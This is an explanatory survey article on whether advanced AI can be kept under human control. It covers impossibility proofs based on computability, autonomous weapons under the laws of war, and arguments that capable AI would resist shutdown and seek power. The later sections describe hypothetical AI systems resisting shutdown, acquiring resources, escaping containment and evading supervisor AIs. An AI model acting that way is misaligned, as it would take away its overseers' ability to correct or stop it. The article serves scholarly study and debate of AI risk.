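# Whether Advanced AI Can Be Kept Under Human Control, and How the Laws of War Apply to Military AI

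## What control means for AI developers and for the laws of war

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system and to limit its effects. Researchers disagree about whether people can keep that ability as systems become more capable. Some hold that sufficiently advanced AI will by its nature escape control, while others treat control as a difficult but solvable engineering problem. States face a related problem in war, where some weapons can attack without a person approving each strike and software can propose targets faster than staff can check them. The laws of war are older than these systems and place their duties on people.

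### Advanced AI, agents and superintelligence

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as playing a board game. "Advanced AI" is a looser term for general-purpose systems, which handle many kinds of work, and for the stronger systems that may follow them. Many of these systems now run as agents, which take a series of steps towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little human direction between the steps. The person who gives an agent its goal sees the result but may never look at the steps.

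Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best humans in practically every field. Some researchers expect it to emerge through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

*Research acceleration* (2026), by OpenAI, estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. In November, the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that a specialised OpenAI model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Progress is weaker on tasks where success cannot be checked automatically. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design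 new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car takes the command almost literally and stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it first looks for a safe place to stop, such as the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that they probably want a toilet, and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car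 needs no command and stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy considers the AI to be in control in this last case.

From the car that obeys literally to the one that drives its passenger to the gym, the system supplies more and more of the judgement. Yampolskiy argues that people give contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, so a system that leaves them in charge will sometimes do harm. A system that knows better and acts on its own does not have to follow such orders, but then people are no longer in control. He concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety.

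The argument sets a demanding standard because it counts protecting people from their own bad orders as part of solving the control problem. If control means only the ability to direct, correct or stop a system, a passenger whose vehicle obeys a foolish order to stop still has full control. The bad result is a safety problem, which other means, such as rules about who may give orders, might address.

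The four kinds also leave open what happens when the person objects. Suppose the car is heading for the rest stop and the passenger insists on stopping here. A system that infers intentions well might stop or carry on, and it could be called "aligned" either way. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to prevent them. A car could in principle both infer its passenger's intentions and be corrigible.

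### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it aims at

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the methods of control into two groups, and Yampolskiy adopts the division. Capability control limits what a system can do. Developers may run the system in a restricted environment, add an off switch, or set tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt it when it does something forbidden. Motivational control shapes the system's goals so that it does not seek to cause harm, even where no limit would prevent it.

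The two approaches require different knowledge. A developer can limit a system without understanding its aims, provided that the limit holds. To shape its aims, the developer must know which aims to instil and check that the system acquired them. Yampolskiy quotes a formal definition of alignment, the match between a system's aims and people's, that shows how demanding this is. Let H(x) be the value that a person puts on an option x, and A(x) the value that the system puts on it. The system is aligned with the person over a set of options if, whenever the person values an option y at least as much as an option x, so does the system. Formally, H(x) ≤ H(y) implies A(x) ≤ A(y) for every two options x and y in the set.

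A system that rates all options equally meets this condition, so the formula rules out conflict but does not ensure that the system helps. It also covers only the options in the set, so a system whose preferences match people's in every situation its developers tested may still differ from them in one nobody thought of. Worley, who proposed the definition, adds that the person must know enough about the system to believe it shares their values, which makes alignment partly a problem of evidence.

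Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability controls are at best temporary measures against a superintelligence. A limit works only until the system can get around it, and he expects that developers will have to build in the right aims during design, since adding them after release would probably be too late. Because this judgement concerns a hypothetical system, it is no reason to think that limits fail on the products companies sell today, but it is a reason to ask how long those limits will last.

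### What the claim that people can control AI may mean

Two people who disagree about whether AI is controllable may both be right, because they may have in mind different systems, levels of reliability, time periods or people in control.

Yampolskiy analysed the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself repeatedly, reasoning that a method able to handle the hardest system would also handle simpler ones. But if no method can handle the hardest system, simpler ones may still be controllable. He accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and fully control it, and he left the cases in between for later work. The mathematical arguments for impossibility are about whether one method can work for every possible system, so they leave open whether engineers can control a particular one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Yampolskiy quotes at length,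 similarly argued that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design people will ever think of, which a single working design would refute.

However, a single controllable design would not make the world safe. If one uncontrolled system could do enough damage, the practical question is whether people can control all the advanced systems they actually build, which are far fewer than all possible systems.

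Even a claim about one model needs care, because versions of it can have different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts who may use it. A test that finds Fable 5.2 under control is therefore little evidence that Mythos 5.2 is too.

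Yampolskiy's standard for reliability is certainty. He thinks people can at best make AI safer, not completely safe, and that this is not enough where human survival is at stake. Yudkowsky argued that proving control impossible requires showing that a system cannot keep stable aims through many rounds of self-modification, even if a low cumulative probability of failure is allowed. A proof that certainty is unattainable would show that control is impossible by Yampolskiy's standard but not by Yudkowsky's. Much of the dispute about impossibility depends on which standard a person accepts.

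Cumulative risk can be much higher than annual risk. If a system has a probability p of serious failure in any one year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century. People live with such odds for failures they can repair, but a low annual rate is much less reassuring when nobody would survive to repair the failure. This is the sound part of Yampolskiy's demand.

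Evidence about this year's models may be a poor guide to next year's. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check the figure because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, developers have less time to learn whether a safeguard works on one generation of models before the next arrives.

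Finally, control is held by particular people or groups. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that one person or group may have control where another has lost it. Their definition focuses on what people want from the world, such as a dependable supply of food, rather than on the machine. On this view, disruption by AI systems far below superintelligence can cause a society to lose control, even if no system takes control in its place. A company might therefore be able to switch off its own model at any moment while the people who depend on that model have no say. The narrower sense of control, the ability to direct, correct or stop a system and limit its effects, suits engineering questions, but it also requires specifying who has that ability.

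### The laws of war, autonomous weapons and decision support

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, limits how parties fight an armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions are its core. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, added the main rules on attacks in international armed conflict. Parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

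An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Human Rights Watch emphasizes in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that these decisions come from processing sensor data rather than from human input. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its appearance or technology. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its operator makes every decision about targets and force, and, as the Turkish broadcaster A News pointed out, some autonomous weapons use no AI. A person still gives the command to activate the weapon, but may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

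A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or plans, which people then decide on. Press investigations have described two such tools, Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. In *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the Romanian outlet Prompt Media cautions against treating them as autonomous weapons, because they help choose targets but do not carry out attacks.

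The legal line between autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets to a human is clearer than the practical one. Prompt Media notes the risk that operators come to approve a system's recommendations automatically, and that the speed of automated operations leaves them little time to verify anything. A warship's defensive gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles over open sea is an autonomous weapon, but its crew can say in advance what it will hit. An officer who approves a list of targets in seconds may know less about each one than that crew does.

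States discuss special rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In November 2026 its review conference gave a group of government experts two more years to work on an instrument, and left open whether the result will be legally binding. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". This phrase refers to control over force and its effects on people, whereas AI developers usually use "control" to mean control of the AI system itself.

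A weapon can work exactly as its designers intended and still cause harm that its user did not expect, because civilians may enter the area after activation. A commander therefore has to predict what will happen around the weapon as well as what the weapon will do. The ICRC has warned, A News reported, that difficulties in predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. The disputes over military AI and advanced AI both depend on whether people can foresee what a system will do and limit its effects. Developers of advanced AI face both difficulties when they try to predict a system's behavior before they release it and to contain the damage if they were wrong.

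## The argument that full control is mathematically impossible

The most ambitious argument that advanced AI will escape control comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Its best-known result dates from 1936 and concerns ordinary computer programs. Several authors have applied this result to AI, arguing that nobody can guarantee the safety of a capable enough system because no procedure can work out in advance everything it will do. The classical theorems are not in dispute, but their implications for the systems that companies build depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

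### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, while others run forever, for example because they keep repeating the same step. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, which will happen. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops. A program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or run forever.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alonzo Church reached the same result independently. If somebody had written a perfect halting checker, a programmer could write a new program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Melo, Máximo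 and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the checker to a librarian's catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. If one author promises to look up the entry for his own book and do the reverse, no entry for that book can be correct.

Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. People can still answer it in many individual cases. For example, whether a program will eventually stop is an undecidable question, but a program with a single print instruction clearly will.

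In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about a program's behaviour. He proved that any property that depends only on what a program computes is undecidable, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Examples include whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted range. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which is easy to measure. Safety depends on what a system does, and some programs are safe while others are not, so no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe.

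### The containment proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to superintelligence. They begin with a best case, in which people have a perfect prison for the system and experts can test it there before deciding whether to release it. They call the system containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Blocking every action would prevent harm, but it would not count as containment, and it would make the machine useless.

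The argument uses two functions, Harm and Control. Harm takes a program R and its input D, which represents the state of the world, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. It must work out the consequences in isolation from the outside world so that the check itself is harmless. Control blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE. Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so the only difficulty is writing Harm.

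To show that Harm cannot exist, they construct a small program, HaltHarm. It takes any program T with any input I and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
2. When T has finished, it carries out HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step cannot hurt anyone, because T runs in isolation. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the second step and harms people. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches that step. If Harm gave the right answer for every program, then applying it to HaltHarm with T and I as input would return TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if it runs for ever. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no algorithm can do what Harm is supposed to do.

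So far the proof shows only that no algorithm can judge every program, but a superintelligence is one program. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can run any program that any computer can run, can receive any input to those programs, and can take at least one harmful action. Predicting whether this machine will do harm then requires predicting whether every possible T halts. They add that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because Rice's theorem also applies to the property of displaying superintelligence.

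The assumption is less exotic than it sounds, since an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and so can an agent with access to a programming environment. Real memory is finite, which in principle avoids the impossibility. Melo and colleagues note that a computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so an observer who waits long enough will see it either stop or repeat itself. But for a single kilobyte, that number has nearly 2,500 digits, so the wait could be far too long to be practical.

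### One program or every program

The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied the month after publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no single procedure can accurately predict what every piece of code will do. Engineers, however, want to know what a particular program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification, and they can write code in ways that make such proofs easier.

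This reply is not enough on its own, because if the one program can run any other program, the general problem returns even when its code is known perfectly. CSER therefore adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a useful system would pick routines that are likely to finish and to help. As Turing observed, a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle.

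Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argue that formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program has a given property, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, so such restrictions would defeat its purpose.

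The two sides disagree about how much freedom a system needs to be useful, and no theorem settles that. The popularity of coding agents favours Alfonseca and colleagues, since much of an agent's value lies in writing and running new code. But their proof requires that a system can both run any program and take a harmful action when the program finishes. An agent can run any code in a closed environment with a time limit, and no computation inside will reach HarmHumans if the environment offers no such action. The proof does not address whether the agent could escape that environment, which is an engineering question.

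CSER claims only that predicting an AI's behaviour is possible in principle, which does not make it feasible in practice. CSER also calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

### Accepting some error

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge a possible way around their result. Researchers deal with other undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers, and the same approach to containment could at best make the error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. People use their phones with justified confidence even though nobody has proved that opening an application will not set off a chain of events that launches missiles. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that similar confidence would be safe with a superintelligence, and they say that computability theory cannot answer the question.

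The proof does not rule out a checker that makes mistakes only by blocking harmless systems. Suppose a checker allows a program to run only if it finds a proof within an hour that the program is safe. If the assumptions behind the proofs are true, this checker never passes a harmful program. It will block some harmless ones, and Rice's theorem implies that no improvement can prevent this entirely. This kind of control is therefore mathematically possible, but the argument does not show that enough useful programs would get through.

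The difficulty of analyzing a program can also grow very fast with its size. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. The record-holder they cite with six internal states writes more than 10^18267 symbols. No single method can identify the busy beaver of every size. A method may exist for any particular size, but its complexity must grow without limit as the programs get larger. A superintelligence would be far larger than a six-state program, so a solution for one system may be possible in theory but impractical.

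### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that safety is undecidable for arbitrary systems. They argue that developers should therefore not rely on certifying finished models, but should start from a finite set of components they have proved safe and combine them only through operations that preserve safety. Every system built this way is safe, and there are infinitely many of them.

Their scheme relies on a judge, a function that takes a system's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A neural network without open-ended loops performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. Whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output is therefore decidable, but checking every input is impractical. Even at 300 bits, fewer than forty characters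 of text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any rejected output with a harmless substitute. The filtered system always satisfies the judge, but it requires extra computation and may lose some accuracy.

Agents complicate the scheme. In their earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model may halt every time it is run and still be part of an agent that never halts, because the agent keeps running the model in a loop. The judge may then never receive a final output to examine. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They want the limit to be small enough to make checking practical, on the order of 2^80 steps, with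 about 32 final states that specialists could examine one by one. A computer that performed 10^18 checks a second would finish 2^80 checks in about two weeks.

Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned, but does not make it aligned. Developers could use the same technique to build a provably misaligned system. Building the judge is harder. In their example of a program that recognises pictures of cats, keeping a number between 0 and 1 takes one line of code. For an agent that sends messages and moves money, the judge would have to predict how each action affects people, which is what the function Harm was supposed to do. A step limit shortens the run that the judge must cover, but the effects can continue after the agent stops.

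### Disobedience, the worst case and perpetual safety

Yampolskiy, who applied Rice's theorem to AI in 2020, anticipated the objection that engineers can design one particular AI to be safe. He accepts this in theory but argues that the first general AI will probably come from people who gave safety little thought. He estimates that about 1 per cent of researchers focus on safety, because a leading machine-learning conference drew over 10,000 people and a safety workshop there drew up to 100. Even if safety-minded researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, they would have at most a 9 per cent chance of building general AI first, leaving a 91 per cent chance that people will have to deal with what he calls an arbitrary AI. Workshop attendance is weak evidence of how the leading developers design their products. A carelessly designed AI is also still a particular program,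 which may be hard to verify without being unverifiable in Rice's sense. The worry that competition will produce systems nobody can check is reasonable, but it is about incentives and does not show that control is mathematically impossible.

His own proof that people cannot have both complete control and safety considers each kind of control in turn. Against explicit control, in which the system obeys commands literally, he imagines ordering it to "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. He distinguishes this paradox from an order that is merely impossible to carry out, such as drawing a four-sided triangle. The paradox shows that no system can obey every conceivable order. But no soldier could obey the order to disobey either, and a machine that reports the contradiction and waits for another instruction remains as easy to direct,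 correct or stop as before.

At the other extreme, Yampolskiy considers Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should carry out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". He objects that the AI would be serving an improved successor to present humanity, whose values people today might reject. This is a serious objection to the design. He treats the remaining kinds of control as mixtures of the two extremes that guarantee neither control nor safety. He also grants that developers could give up some capability to keep some control, which his proof does not rule out, and that such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

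Yampolskiy also uses a result from control theory. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and he infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model it. But how much people must model depends on what they want to regulate, and stopping a machine usually requires less understanding than steering it.

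In the draft philosophy paper *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) tries to prove by definition alone that humans cannot control a superintelligence. He argues that whoever limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is, which no human is. But a less intelligent organism can control a more intelligent one, as a parasitic fungus does with the ants it infects. Rudnick responds by restricting his premise to superintelligences, which comes close to assuming his conclusion.

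Yampolskiy focuses on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, much as cryptographers design codes against the strongest attacker. He expects technology to force people to face this hardest case eventually, with only one chance to get it right. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared the task to building a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said people might do well with the next few models, but the systems keep learning, eventually modify themselves and meet people who want to misuse them. In another remark that year, quoted in the online essay *Designing for perpetual control*, he emphasized software that rewrites its own code indefinitely, so that every new version must be as safe as the last.

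Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break this argument into its premises. Yampolskiy states that an existential failure allows no second attempt, so developers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century or more. His argument also relies on an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

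Perpetual motion is impossible because every design would violate the conservation of energy, but no known law makes safe AI impossible in the same way. The comparison therefore rests on the poor record of software, which is strong evidence against perfection but weaker evidence of how bad the failures will be. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that making a system do something unintended is far from making it destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that the damage from a failure grows with the system's capability.

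Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and found that both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They differ in their forecasts of how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Engineers can learn from serious failures if survivable ones come first, but if the first serious failure is final, even a low error rate is too high. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy concluded that a pause would not be enough and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

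### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) has since formalized the idea that safety must survive every change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that, for a certain class of these rules, no algorithm can determine for every program, before a change, whether a safety property will survive it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status after the change", which is itself a property of what the program computes. He concludes that nobody can guarantee that one version's safety certificate will hold for the next, and that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can receive a lasting certificate.

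The work is a preprint on Zenodo, an open repository that does not referee papers, and it names no journal or peer review. Its main inference has a gap, because the theorem covers all programs, including those whose present safety is unknown, while the conclusion concerns only programs already certified as safe. In the preprint's own example, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the modification rule turns every program into one that responds to at most a single input. No program is safe after that change, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next will not be. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion does hold for some other rules. If the new version runs whatever program the old version's output encodes, predicting its safety means solving the halting problem. The limit therefore applies to some forms of self-modification, and developers can try to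 avoid them. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of changes, though the restriction would reduce its capacity for self-improvement.

He extends the argument to proposals for having one AI supervise another. A supervisor that inspects only part of a system's behaviour can miss a change in the rest. A supervisor able to follow all of it would have to be a general system too, and if it also rewrites itself, its future reliability is as uncertain as that of the system it supervises. A third system watching the second would have the same problem. The objection to general supervisors depends on the proof's assumption that they modify themselves. Developers could instead freeze a supervisor and check it again whenever they updated it, though it might fall behind the systems it watches.

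Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for a fixed system in a fixed, finite environment, because an exhaustive search will eventually give the answer. The search may be too long to finish, as it is for chess, which has around 10^44 positions. He objects to Melo and colleagues that a certificate for one finite machine does not extend to all the finite machines it might become, and by a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot no algorithm can decide such questions for every finite configuration. Melo and colleagues' approach can still work if the system stops after every change and waits for people to check the new version before it runs. He also accepts that it is an empirical question whether any actual system ever becomes unsafe in a way its checkers miss.

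### What the theorems rule out and what they leave open

The theorems rule out a universal safety test, an algorithm that takes any AI system and always returns the right verdict. No regulator can require such a test, and more computing power will not produce one. The limit also applies to a superintelligence, which could not predict the behaviour of every program it might write. If a system can run any program and take harmful actions, or can rewrite itself by any rule, the theorems rule out a checker for it that never misses harm and never raises a false alarm.

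They leave open whether engineers can prove useful things about a particular system, or build powerful systems restricted enough to check. They also don't rule out a checker that blocks whatever it cannot verify as safe, or methods that accept a small risk of error. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from the same classical results that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, unpredictable behaviour need not be harmful, and a system may be safe even if nobody can prove it.

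These limits are a strong reason not to build a superintelligence for anyone who, like Yampolskiy, demands certainty about all future systems. Someone willing to accept a small risk needs to know how large it is, and computability theory doesn't provide an estimate. The size of the risk depends partly on whether a capable system would have its own reasons to exploit what its checkers miss.

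## The argument that capable AI would resist being stopped

Gaps in a safety check matter more if the system under test has a reason to look for them. Several researchers argue that a capable AI would have such a reason whatever its goal, because it could not pursue that goal once people switched it off. The argument assumes only that the AI plans ahead and understands that people could interrupt its plans, not that it is malicious, conscious or afraid of death.

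### Instrumental convergence

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different final goals would share a few instrumental ones. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He claimed that achieving certain instrumental goals makes an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence.

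Bostrom's list of such goals includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goal unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, developing technology and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. Each item on the list would help it. It would never finish the proof if people switched it off or gave it a different goal, and it would finish sooner with more computers. It might therefore turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into computing equipment.

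Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. If he is right, a system could understand that people object to its plan and still have no reason of its own to care.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this idea into an argument whose steps can be examined separately. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. His premises are that by 2070:

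1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
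5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, and combined them into a rough estimate of 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He called the original figure highly unstable, and it reflects his personal judgement, since there is no record of past cases to calculate it from.

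Instrumental convergence supports the premises about building safe systems and about power-seeking. Carlsmith illustrates power-seeking with an imagined AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends power to only one of two towns during storms. This is harmful, but people can correct it. The system becomes much more dangerous if it also breaks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists when engineers try to remove it. Carlsmith expects flawed goals to lead to such behaviour by default, because power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

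He offers a simple experiment as an early sign. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. The players had learned that controlling resources helped them win. It is unclear how far they were planning, and nobody had trained them not to take the ramps.

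Many people show no interest in power, but their restraint depends partly on how hard power is to get. Carlsmith points out that most people do not try to found a billion-dollar company because the effort is rarely worth it, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system far more capable than the people around it might gain power easily, and so might not show the same restraint.

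Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as a claim about how AI systems will tend to behave that could be false. Training might produce a system that has flawed goals but never considers plans that involve seizing power. He doubts this would be easy, because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet consistently ignore this. He also says this is one of the parts of his argument where abstractions are most likely to mislead.

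### What the theorem about shutdown proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace intuition with proof. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always chooses the actions that maximise its reward. They asked what such an agent would do if nobody knew which states were rewarding.

A small decision tree shows the reasoning. The agent makes one choice:

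- If it accepts shutdown, it ends in the state Off and stays there.
- If it stays on, it can go on to A, B or C and remain there.

Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the four final states (Off, A, B and C) have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. In 6 of the 24 possible orders, Off has the highest reward, so the agent does best by accepting shutdown. In the other 18, the best state is A, B or C, so the agent does best by staying on. Three-quarters of the possible goals therefore favour staying on, although none of them rewards survival itself.

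The general proof works by swapping rewards. Take any order in which Off is best and exchange its reward with that of A. The agent now prefers A and avoids shutdown. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. Swapping Off with B or C gives two more counterparts, which is why the tree has a ratio of three to one. For a similar small example, Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised that lower bound to three-quarters. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves a vast number of possible outcomes, perhaps only one goal in a million would favour dying at once.

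Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best reward an agent could obtain from that state onwards. If the reward of each final state in the tree is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The choice between A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. In this sense the agent seeks power by staying on. But Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where the less powerful of two routes is best for two-thirds of random goals, so the tendency to seek power depends on the layout of the environment.

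"Most" in the theorem means most rearrangements of a given set of rewards, all counted equally. Equal weighting is reasonable if nothing is known about an agent's goals. Developers, however, choose their training methods to make some goals more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that it may still be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

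The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment, and the shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Trained systems rarely act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to decision-makers that do not, provided that changing their goal can redirect them towards many different outcomes. Neither result shows what goals training will produce, and Turner and colleagues state that their work does not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

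### Why training may produce unintended goals

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the fullest recent case that training will produce dangerous goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, who leads the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods resembling today's, everyone on Earth will die. Their claim is limited to such methods, whereas Yampolskiy holds that no method could ever work.

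Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. Engineers understand the adjustment procedure but cannot read the system's aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as though it wants things, because persistence and finding ways around obstacles help it succeed. Their argument does not depend on whether the system has feelings.

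Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect an AI's wants to match what its developers intended. They mainly compare this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and later invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without providing the energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for could not have predicted this. Similarly, an AI could acquire strange preferences that accompanied good performance in training but no longer did so once the system had new options. Yudkowsky and Soares think that few such preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of thriving people. The AI could have reason to act against people without hating them, because they would be using resources it had other uses for and might switch it off or build a rival.

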